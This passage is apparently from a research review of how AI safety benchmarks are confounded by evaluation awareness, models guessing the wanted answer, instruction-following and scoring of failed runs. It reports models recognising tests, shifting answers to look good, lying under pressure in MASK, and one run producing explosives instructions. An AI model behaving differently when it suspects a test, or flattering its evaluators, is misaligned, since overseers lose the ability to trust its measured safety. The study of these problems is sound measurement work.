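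*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same SAD test on 11 models and found no common trend with model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two contamination checks found no sign that the models had memorised the SAD questions.

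The highest value in Manek's study, 0.873, came from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models. Nayan and colleagues also got their best probe result on SAD, 0.860, from the instruction-tuned version of that model. It would be odd if one of the least capable models were also the most aware of testing. When Manek asked the model directly, it gave a usable answer on only 60% of items, and 50.8% of those answers were right.

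When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, accuracy improved weakly with model size. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 0.13 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance. Instruction tuning had a comparable effect, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family at the same size. Reasoning modes made no reliable difference, changing AUROC by less than 0.015 in every Qwen3 model.

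The evidence therefore better supports the claim that test recognition rises across generations of frontier models than the claim that it rises predictably with model size. A new frontier model usually differs from its predecessor in both scale and post-training (the stages that follow initial training on text), and EvalDetectBench does not separate the effects of the two. Benchmark builders need to measure recognition in the models they test, because parameter count is a poor substitute.

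### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions or neatly stated problems, while real users write more loosely, so a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising the format alone. Devbunova used a 2×2 design to separate a prompt's format (benchmark or casual) from its source (a test or real use). The tests in benchmark format came from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a set of school science questions). The casual messages from real use came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To get real requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as test questions. The tests in casual format were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

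Devbunova then trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from benchmark-format tests and casual messages, as in much earlier work, while the other learned from all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
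| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly, regardless of where the prompt came from. Rewriting the casual messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the question template rather than the writing style. The other probe appears to perform much better, but its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues, for example, rather than anything general about testing.

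Nayan and colleagues used these prompts to question 32 models directly. The AUROC of gemma2-9B-Instruct was 0.676 on the chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues, but 0.508 on the 2×2 set. The AUROC of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified more than 90% of the benchmark-format tests correctly, but almost none of the real requests in benchmark format. The best score on the 2×2 set was 0.622, from a model with only a billion parameters.

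The fall is an imprecise measure of the effect of format because the prompts also changed. The labels are also debatable, since a model that sees a question with four lettered options has good reason to call it a test, even if the question began as a user's request. A model that relies on format will still recognise a benchmark written in that format, so r can be high without any deeper understanding of the situation. If the model does rely on format, the builder can lower r by changing it, and a high AUROC on multiple-choice tests is weak evidence that the model would recognise a disposition item written as a casual message.

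A probe may detect more than the model's answers show. Nayan and colleagues built probes from paired questions like those of Nguyen and colleagues and tested them on the 2×2 prompts. The best layer in gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.718, although the model's own answers were close to guessing. But the average across all layers was only 0.537, and picking the best of many layers after seeing the results inflates the score.

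The training pairs also affect which safety tests a probe flags. Devbunova's probes classified none of the prompts from the harmful-request benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. The probe of Nguyen and colleagues flagged all the prompts in a set about insider trading and 94% in one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, but only 37% in a set about lying. These results are a reason to check a probe on known test and non-test prompts before applying it to a new benchmark. They do not contradict one another, since the studies used different models and prompts.

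### Agreement between probes and written statements

Heidari and colleagues compared a probe with a count of verbalised awareness to see whether the prompts with the most test-like activations also produced the most talk of testing. Across their 1,000 MASK prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score for verbalised awareness had an absolute value below 0.19 at every layer of all six models. In four of the models, the probe's highest correlation was lower than the highest one from random directions.

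The experiment was not well suited to finding a strong correlation. More than 93% of the answers had a judge score of 0, which left little variation to predict. All the prompts also came from a single test, MASK, so the data included no real conversations to compare with test prompts. The result shows that a probe cannot identify which MASK prompts will make a model mention testing. It is weaker evidence that the two measures are unrelated in general.

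Figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much the choice of measure can matter in a frontier model. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card (the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model), gives results from Anthropic's automated behavioural tests. In these tests, 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the written text, and 0.3% in both. Another 9.4% were unclear. Counting written statements alone would give 1.1% of turns, while counting either kind of evidence gives 7.6%. Most of the turns with written awareness had no clear sign of it in the activations, so the activations did not capture everything found in the text.

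The same summary reports that the model internally considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Because a transcript contains many turns, a small rate per turn can produce a large rate per transcript. For a benchmark, the relevant rate is the one per scored item, whether that item is a single answer or a whole conversation.

### How recognition changes during training

The developers of Olmo3 released checkpoints from successive stages of its training, which let Heidari and colleagues track recognition across them. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers, and a final stage develops its written reasoning. The table shows the share of answers to the MASK prompts that contained any sign of verbalised awareness.

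| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Reasoning | 3.23% | 6.10% |

Most of the increase in the smaller model came with supervised fine-tuning, while the larger model showed a further increase at the reasoning stage. Some of this may be because the models comment more on their tasks after training, since a base model has little reason to discuss what a prompt is for. But the probes also improved after supervised fine-tuning, which more commentary does not easily explain. The probe's direction hardly changed after that stage.

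Larger increases have occurred in frontier models. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes verbalised awareness rising from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work on OpenAI's o3 in which reinforcement learning for capabilities alone led to reasoning about the evaluation process. Developers can therefore produce such reasoning without training on safety tests. Two models with the same capability score may have very different values of r because their developers trained them differently.

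### Recognition in recent Claude models

Apollo Research found its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 unreliable, the clearest case of recognition preventing an outside assessment. Anthropic's system card for the model (2026) covers evaluation awareness in its own alignment assessment. According to Heidari and colleagues, the card also records that Apollo declined to issue an assessment. Frequent statements about testing show that r is high, but they don't show the size of e, the resulting shift in behaviour.

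Later system cards describe the same problem. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the card, Anthropic found more verbalised awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos, but data from its auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so counting written statements would again underestimate them.

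The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, and that its verbalised awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models (Anthropic, 2026). A better disposition would raise alignment scores, but so would more frequent recognition of the tests with no change in disposition, as in the first of the invented examples. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour.

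## Testing whether models can guess the wanted answer

A model can raise its safety score without suspecting a test, because many items make the wanted answer obvious from the question alone. Here is an invented item in the style of the ambiguous half of BBQ, a test of social bias: "A Dutch nurse and a Nigerian nurse shared the night shift. Which of them forgot to lock the medicine cabinet?" The options are the Dutch nurse, the Nigerian nurse and "cannot be determined". On every ambiguous item, the answer scored as correct is some version of "cannot be determined".

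A model may choose that option because the text doesn't name the culprit, or because it has learned that naming either nurse would look prejudiced. Full marks therefore show that the model can give the expected answer when a question puts two groups side by side and lets it avoid choosing between them. They are much weaker evidence that it would treat the two nurses equally when writing their appraisals, where no answer is obviously the safe one.

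Personality and values questionnaires have the same problem. Anyone who rates the statement "I lose my temper easily" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) can see which end of the scale looks better. Psychologists use the term "socially desirable responding" for people's tendency to shift their answers towards that end. An item is transparent if respondents can easily tell which answer its author wants, and opaque if they can't.

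### Flattering answers on questionnaires

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. People generally prefer high scores on four of these (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness) and a low score on neuroticism. The researchers put between one and 20 statements in each prompt and started a new session for every batch. A larger batch makes the purpose easier to recognise. From five statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

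When the batch grew from one statement to 20, GPT-4's answers moved in the desirable direction on all five traits. The average shift was 0.82 points on the five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Neuroticism, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Salecha and colleagues compared models using batches of one and ten statements. The table pairs models from the same family and gives the shift in human standard deviations.

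| Smaller or older model | Shift | Larger or newer model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 | Llama 3 | 0.98 |

In each family, the more capable model's answers shifted at least twice as far. Rewording the statements and shuffling their order made little difference, so memorised answers probably don't explain the shift. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as giving it five statements at once, which suggests the shift came from information about the survey rather than the length of the prompt.

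But the design misses some of the bias. The more flattering answer to "I lose my temper easily" is just as obvious when the statement appears alone, so a model's answers may already be biased in the one-statement baseline. GPT-4's baseline scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3, so they may also reflect a habit of giving noncommittal answers rather than a candid self-description.

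Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles. It answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the effect size was:

**d = average shift across the characters / standard deviation of the shifts**

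The sign of d is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a shift towards the desirable end. With ordinary rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted that way, and all the shifts were statistically significant. These effect sizes are not comparable with the human standard deviations in the table, because d can be large when the shift is small but uniform. For example, if the characters' scores rise by 0.2 points on average and the standard deviation of the rises is 0.1, d is 2.

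Instructing a model to make a good impression shows whether it can identify and give the answers that look good. It doesn't show how often the model gives them unprompted, which is closer to what Salecha and colleagues measured. This may be why the trends differ. Okada and colleagues found no consistent relation with model size. Some smaller models' answers shifted little, and some larger models' answers still shifted measurably under a format designed to prevent it.

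If even the smallest current models can identify the flattering answer to a personality item, differences in that ability can't explain why their scores on such items differ. Models could still differ in how readily they give that answer. The ability is more likely to produce a correlation with capability on subtler items, where only some models can work out which answer the item's author wants.

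### Stated values and chosen actions

If models describe themselves too favourably, their choices should not match their descriptions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) studies this using a distinction from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in detailed scenarios.

Comparisons of models' stated values with their choices have found large differences. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested whether six models chose actions that matched their stated values, and found substantial gaps whose size varied by value, culture and social topic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people on a 40-item values questionnaire and on choices in scenarios. In both groups, stated values matched the values behind the choices only weakly.

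The models in that study also resembled one another far more than the people did. Correlations between the models' value profiles ranged from 0.85 to 1.0 on the questionnaire and were close to 1 in the scenarios, so rewriting the questionnaire as scenarios did not make the models easier to tell apart. All ten models may have been aiming at the same approved answers, but similar training could also have given them similar values.

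A model's choices can differ from its stated values for reasons other than flattery. A model that values both honesty and kindness has to give up some of one when they conflict. Measurement error also lowers the correlation between questionnaire answers and scenario choices. If each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is at most √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, even when the underlying values are identical. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Rozen and colleagues found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

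*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers another explanation, that models lack the self-knowledge to describe themselves correctly. The study left out behaviours it could not measure reliably. The models' self-descriptions were stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but each model's self-description fitted other models about as well. Asking in ways that reduced the pressure to look good revealed some suppressed answers but did not make the self-descriptions accurate. A safety benchmark should therefore score a model's choices rather than its self-description. This doesn't solve the problem of transparency, since the wanted choice may be as easy to guess as the wanted self-description.

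### Job candidates who work out the criteria

Personnel psychologists have studied the same problem in people since the 1990s. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, review research on candidates' "ability to identify criteria", meaning how well they perceive what the assessors are rating. Candidates all know they are being tested, but they differ in whether they realise, for instance, that a group discussion is meant to assess assertiveness, or mistakenly try to be cooperative.

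Much of this research took place in assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates perform simulated work tasks. After each task, the candidates write down which qualities they think the assessors were rating, with examples of the relevant behaviour. Trained raters then compare these guesses with the qualities the assessors actually rated. They score each quality from 0 (no guess fits) to 3 (a guess fits completely), and the candidate's result is the average over all qualities and tasks. Raters agree well on the scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 in one study.

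Across the studies in the review, the ability to identify criteria correlates at 0.20 to 0.30 with cognitive ability, and at 0.23 to 0.49 with performance in assessment centres, interviews and personality inventories. In *I Know What You Want to Know*, Melchers, Klehe and colleagues found that it explained differences in job interview performance that cognitive ability did not. Kleinmann and colleagues reanalysed an earlier dataset and found that cognitive ability no longer significantly predicted ratings once they controlled for the ability to identify criteria. This is consistent with brighter candidates scoring higher because they are better at guessing the criteria.

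Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of the correlation this chain could create, from about 0.05 (0.20 × 0.23) to about 0.15 (0.30 × 0.49), if the second link is causal. Many safety benchmarks have much larger correlations with capability. However, the models in a benchmark differ far more in ability than the applicants for a single job do, so the figure for models could be much larger.

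Situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and list possible responses, provide evidence on the effect of wording. Some ask candidates what one should do, and others ask what they would do. A 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues found that scores on "should" versions correlate more strongly with cognitive ability. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* found the same in a medical college admissions round, in which 2,184 candidates were randomly given one of two versions that differed only in this instruction. Average scores on the two versions hardly differed, although they had differed in earlier studies where candidates had little at stake. A plausible explanation is that people competing for a place answer "would" questions much as they answer "should" questions. Replacing "should" with "would" in a benchmark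 may therefore weaken its correlation with capability without making the answers more candid.

The comparison with models is limited because guessing the criteria is not necessarily a flaw in a job candidate. An employer may want someone who can do it, since managers often have to work out what others expect of them. In one study in the review, the ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, compared with 0.21 for the assessment centre's own scores. Telling candidates the criteria in advance can also make a test less predictive. Scores from one assessment centre predicted performance in a second at 0.62 when candidates had to guess the criteria, and at 0.34 when they knew them. In a study of flight simulation, ratings of directiveness correlated with pilots' self-reported directiveness a year later at 0.43 when the pilots were not told the criteria and −0.02 when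 they were.

A model's skill at guessing the wanted answer helps its users only if real situations also make the right conduct clear and the model then follows it. Safety tests often concern situations where the right conduct is less clear, such as an agent working overnight with nobody reading its logs. Motives also differ, since nearly all job candidates want the job, while a model's tendency to give the wanted answer depends on its training and may vary between developers.

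### Measuring the guess and its effect

Kleinmann's questionnaire is easy to adapt for models, and it works better in one respect. A benchmark builder can question the model in a separate session, so the question cannot influence the answers that count, and the model has no earlier answer to justify. The builder shows the item and asks what it measures and which option its author would score highest. With k options, a model that guesses at random is right 1/k of the time. If it is actually right on a share p of the items, the following formula corrects for chance:

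**corrected accuracy = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)**

For example, a model that answers 80% of three-option items correctly has a corrected accuracy of (0.80 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.70. Items with free-form answers need the 0-to-3 scale instead. If corrected accuracy rises with capability across models, capability may affect the score by helping models guess the wanted answer.

The result shows what a model can work out when asked, but the model may not think about the author's wishes when it simply answers the item. The word "author" may also suggest a test, so it helps to ask in another session which reply most people would approve of. If the model picks the same option, it can find the wanted answer without suspecting a test.

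Knowing the wanted answer matters only if the model's choices depend on it. To check this, the builder can write each situation in a transparent and an opaque version. In an invented example, the transparent version reads: "A customer asks whether this used car has been in an accident. It has. Do you tell her?" In the opaque version, the model writes an advertisement for the car from a page of notes that mention the accident between the mileage and the tyres. The score is the share of cases in which the buyer learns of the accident. Invented scores for two models might look like this:

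| Model | Transparent items | Opaque items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Stronger | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The stronger model leads by 0.20 on the transparent items but by only 0.02 on the opaque ones, so its apparent advantage in honesty largely disappears when nobody points out that honesty is at issue. Before drawing this conclusion, the builder has to rule out the possibility that a model omitted the accident because it lost track of the notes, in which case the opaque items measure reading ability. Asking the model in a separate session whether the notes mention an accident would identify these cases.

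In tests of bias, factorial surveys hide the wanted answer more systematically. Researchers vary several features of a described person at random and estimate the effect of each from many answers, so no single question reveals which feature they are interested in. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses this method to compare people with language models. In the nurses' case, a model could rate hundreds of appraisals in which nationality, experience and punctuality all vary.

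### Choosing between equally attractive options

Another approach is to leave the item transparent but make every option look equally good. Okada and colleagues built a questionnaire of this kind in three steps:

1. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how socially desirable each of 98 personality statements was, on a scale from 1 to 9.
2. An optimisation program selected 30 pairs of statements. The statements in a pair concerned different traits but had almost the same rating, with an average gap of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.18.
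3. The tested model judged which statement in each pair described it better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale.

Under this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts between the honest and good-impression instructions remained significant.

Scoring such a test takes some care. If the builder just counts how often a model prefers the statements for each trait, every point for one trait is a point lost for another. All models then have the same total, and none can score high on everything. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that gives each statement a utility, μ, which depends on the respondent's level of the trait in question. The strength of preference for the right-hand statement is:

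**η = (μ(right) − μ(left)) / √2**

The fitting procedure looks for the trait levels that best explain all the comparisons together, which makes the scores of different models comparable.

However, the forced choices recovered the characters' intended profiles less well than ordinary ratings did, although most correlations with those profiles stayed at or above 0.50. Some of this loss may come from having 30 answers to analyse instead of 60. *Strangers to Themselves* found no general advantage for a similar format, which helped only where direct questions led models to deny a tendency. The two results are compatible, because Okada's models had an assigned character to describe, while a model that describes itself may have no accurate self-description to give.

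Matched options work for choices between two good things, such as candour and tact. They are much harder to write for serious misconduct such as blackmail, which looks worse than the alternatives. A test builder can disguise the blackmail as firm negotiation, but the model then faces a different situation.

### Reversing the wanted answer

Reversal checks whether a model is following a simple rule about which answers tend to be good. The mildest form changes only the wording, so "I lose my temper easily" becomes "I do not lose my temper easily". Salecha and colleagues found that negating all the statements reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations. A tendency to agree with any statement may therefore explain part of the original shift, but it can't explain all of it. The flattering answer to a negated statement is still easy to identify, since it has only moved to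 the other end of the scale.

A stronger form of reversal changes the facts so that the usual answer becomes wrong. BBQ does this in its disambiguated half, where the text would say which nurse left the cabinet open. A model that always answers "cannot be determined" gets 100% on the ambiguous items and 0% on the disambiguated ones, so builders should report the two scores separately.

Reversed items catch crude guessing, but a model that reads each situation closely and works out what its author wants will pass both the original and the reversed items. More capable models are presumably better at this. A benchmark with reversed items therefore still needs items that make the wanted answer hard to infer.

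### When the model guesses that its ability is on trial

Models can also guess wrongly what a tester wants. In a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhuang and Aranguri sorted the remarks about testing in Qwen3-32B's reasoning about harmful requests. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it thought the user was testing its ability, for instance to follow instructions, but 25.2% of the time when it thought the user was testing its boundaries, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 24 points when the researchers altered the model's activations to weaken evaluation awareness, and 46 points when they altered them to strengthen it.

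The unaltered model's gap shrinks to about 25 points if every request counts equally, because different requests prompt different suspicions. For 52 of the requests, Zhuang and Aranguri tested for a causal effect by taking reasoning that did not mention testing and replacing one sentence with a remark about what the user might be testing. They then let the model continue from that point 50 times. The table gives the refusal rates for five of the remarks.

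| Inserted remark: "Wait, the user might be testing…" | Refusals |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

Ten of the eleven specific remarks moved refusals in the expected direction compared with the vague "testing me", and a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed a similar pattern. The exception was "if I can generate such content", which slightly raised refusals even though the researchers had classed it as a remark about ability. The largest contrast, 21.9 points, is hard to interpret because "my ability to refuse" is close to an instruction to refuse. The more neutral "my boundaries" differed from the vague remark by less than two points, which could be due to chance.

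The supposed purpose of the test therefore determines whether the model refuses more or less than it would on a vague suspicion. Compared with no suspicion at all, suspecting a test of ability still seems to raise this model's refusals, though by less than a vague suspicion does. The original runs, without an inserted remark, had a refusal rate of 42.3%, lower than with any of the remarks, but that baseline is imprecise because there was only one run per request.

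Test builders who report a rate of verbalised awareness should also record what each remark implies about the tester's purpose. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separate remarks such as "This looks like a benchmark question" from those in which the model recognises a test of its safety guidelines. A reader can infer which answer the model thinks the tester wants only from the second kind.

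Items with elaborate formatting rules are especially likely to mislead a model about what they test. One of Zhuang and Aranguri's requests was for instructions for making explosives, in two parts that each had to begin with a set phrase. In one run, Qwen3-32B reasoned that the user might be checking whether it followed the format, planned a harmless outline for the second part, and then wrote the dangerous instructions anyway.

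## Checking whether instruction-following explains the score

Sometimes the prompt tells the model how to behave. Suppose a bank's chatbot is instructed "Never reveal one customer's details to another", and a tester asks it for a neighbour's balance. The model can refuse without recognising a test or guessing what the tester wants. It only has to remember and apply the rule, which more capable models generally do better. Following an instruction well can also lower a safety score, as with the merchant told to finish with the most gold.

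### Prompts that ask for good behaviour

An early demonstration came from MACHIAVELLI, the text adventures on which more capable models scored somewhat worse. Pan and colleagues released the benchmark in 2023 with 134 games, and labelled the scenes for lies, thefts, killings and other misconduct. Their language-model agents ordinarily received the scene, the available actions and a list of achievements to aim for. In a second condition, the prompt also asked for good behaviour. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) quotes part of that prompt: "Do not lie, do not steal, do not harm others". MACHIAVELLI counts all three, so the prompt gives the model much of the scoring rule.

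According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, GPT-4 with the ethical prompt did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 on deception and better on every other kind of misconduct. A third version, which was also told not to care about achievements, behaved best overall. All three agents ran on the same model, so the instructions made the difference. Some achievements require misconduct, such as "Kill a Wish", which goes to players who are very mean to a child. A model's violations in the ordinary condition therefore partly reflect how faithfully it pursues its list of goals.

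*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., 2025) later compared the plain and ethical prompts on ten of the games, using a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Violations were scaled so that an agent acting at random scored 100. The ethical prompt lowered Llama's violations from 103.6 to 97.0, although spying rose from 105.1 to 112.3. Llama earned 12.8 points without the prompt and 12.4 with it, compared with 12.0 for random play and 29.7 for an agent trained on each game. The trained agent committed 62% more violations than the random one. Because Llama did little better than random play, its violations are weak evidence of its tendencies. The prompt may have had a small effect only because the model played badly.

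### Pressure to lie

Instructions push the other way in a benchmark of honesty that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built from 1,500 examples. Richard Ren also led the 2024 study of safetywashing. To keep factual knowledge out of the honesty score, MASK records what a model believes separately from what it says under pressure:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by assigning it a role in which the truth would be inconvenient.
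2. Neutral prompts in separate sessions ask about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. A judge model works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the truth is an inaccuracy.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Evasions, refusals and cases with no consistent belief do not count as lies. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

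Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. Separating belief from statement therefore kept knowledge from raising the honesty score, but the score still tended to fall as training compute increased. The table gives the results for four models in percent. Its last column, recalculated from the published figures, is the honest share of the cases in which the model either lied or was honest.

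| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 27.1 | 43.5 | 29.4 | 56.5 | 38 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18 |

The smallest model has the best honesty score because it rarely gave a clear statement that contradicted a consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a higher honest share, but that measure also leaves out refusals, and refusing is often the right response to a request for disinformation. Ren and colleagues made a narrower correction, removing only the cases with no belief, and the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared under a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying on a prompt if it lies in any of ten attempts.

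Some of the remaining correlation may come from more capable models playing their assigned roles better. The researchers screened out prompts that explicitly tell the model to lie, but the remaining prompts still assign roles and goals, and one of the six prompt types asks for misinformation. An opposing instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B.

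Instruction-following probably isn't the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, models that assigned more value to honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, lied less often (a correlation of −51.9%). But none of these experiments varies the role or goal while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, so they can't show how much of the −59.9% comes from instruction-following.

### Dropping or changing the instruction

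A benchmark builder can check whether instruction-following explains the score by running each item in several versions. In the bank example, one version states the privacy rule, another omits it, and a third tells the chatbot to satisfy every request. Replacing the omitted rule with an unrelated one of similar length, such as a rule about spelling, helps keep the prompts equally demanding.

The builder then compares the change in score across models. If more capable models improve more when the rule is present, instruction-following contributes to the capability correlation. If all models improve equally, the rule raises every score but does not change the ranking. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that adding safety instructions cut unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% in four benchmarks. Such a rule therefore has a small average effect on those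 tests, though the effect could still differ greatly between models.

Omitting a rule may also make the wanted answer harder to guess, so a drop in the score can't be attributed entirely to instruction-following. The version with a conflicting goal helps separate these two effects, because the wanted answer may still be obvious even though the instruction conflicts with it.

### Failures that pass for good conduct

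Format problems can reverse a ranking. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what its tools return. Wang and colleagues ran it on 300 items and scored unusable outputs in three ways. The table shows how often two models resisted the attack.

| Model | Usable outputs | Unusable left out | Unusable counted as safe | Unusable counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
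| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 208 | 35.1% | 55.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller model looks much safer if broken output counts as resistance, and less safe under the other two rules. Across 21 models, the share of usable outputs correlated with capability at 0.55, so the choice of rule affects weak models most. Strong models can also produce unusable output; GPT-5 gave a usable verdict on only 20.1% of the records in R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe agent behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reduced this problem by having a judge model identify which option each answer meant, whatever its format.

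On long tasks, a weak agent may also fail by getting lost before it reaches the harmful step. AgentHarm gives agents harmful multi-step jobs and scores how much of each job they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, although it was among the weakest on science questions. It is unclear from the score alone whether it refused or failed. Mistral Nemo did even worse on the science questions but scored 0.35, so weakness did not guarantee a high safety score.

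The sensible remedy is to score only attempts that show what the model chose. In this invented example, two agents each receive 100 harmful tasks:

| Invented model | Completed | Tried and failed | Refused | Score if failures are safe | Score without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Stronger | 36 | 4 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

When failures count as safe, the weaker model scores (60 + 20)/100 = 0.80 and the stronger model scores (4 + 60)/100 = 0.64. Excluding the failures reverses the order, with the weaker model at 20/40 = 0.50 and the stronger model at 60/96 = 0.63.

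Even the last column makes the weaker model look better than it should. An agent that tries to steal card numbers but mistypes the command has shown that it is willing to steal them. If every attempt counts as bad conduct, the scores are 0.20 and 0.60. The builder should therefore leave out only runs that reveal no choice, such as those with garbled output or those that end before the harmful option appears. A person or a judge model has to read the transcripts to tell these runs from failed attempts.

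Excluding unusable output can also bias the comparison. If the weaker model's hardest items are excluded, its score is based on the easier ones. Builders can compare models on the items where both gave valid output and report the two extreme scores, as in the InjecAgent table. If one model leads at both extremes, unusable output cannot explain its lead.

Excluding failed runs does not remove every effect of instruction-following. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, leaves failed runs out of its safety rate, yet models that followed instructions better still generally had higher safety rates. *LiveClawBench* (2026) is harder to interpret because its score combines credit for completing a task with deductions for violations such as privacy leaks. On its 12 safety cases, GLM-5.1 scored 59.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, the best model on the benchmark's capability tasks, scored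 51.3, but the combined scores do not separate violations from unfinished work.

### Matched harmless tasks

A harmless twin of each task gives a more direct measure of competence. If the harmful task is to collect card numbers from three databases and email them to a stranger, the twin might be to collect order numbers from the same databases and email them to a supplier. Both need the same tools, number of steps and output format. With h as the share of harmful tasks that a model completes and c as the share of harmless twins, a rough estimate of its willingness to do harm is:

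**willingness = h / c**

Suppose the weaker model in the invented example completes 25 of the 100 twins and the stronger one completes 90. Their estimated willingness is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. These estimates match the 80 and 40 harmful tasks the models attempted, and the builder did not have to classify any failures. The method assumes that the twins are as difficult as the harmful tasks and that the model doesn't refuse the twins. The estimate is also imprecise when c is small, because it depends on a handful of successes.

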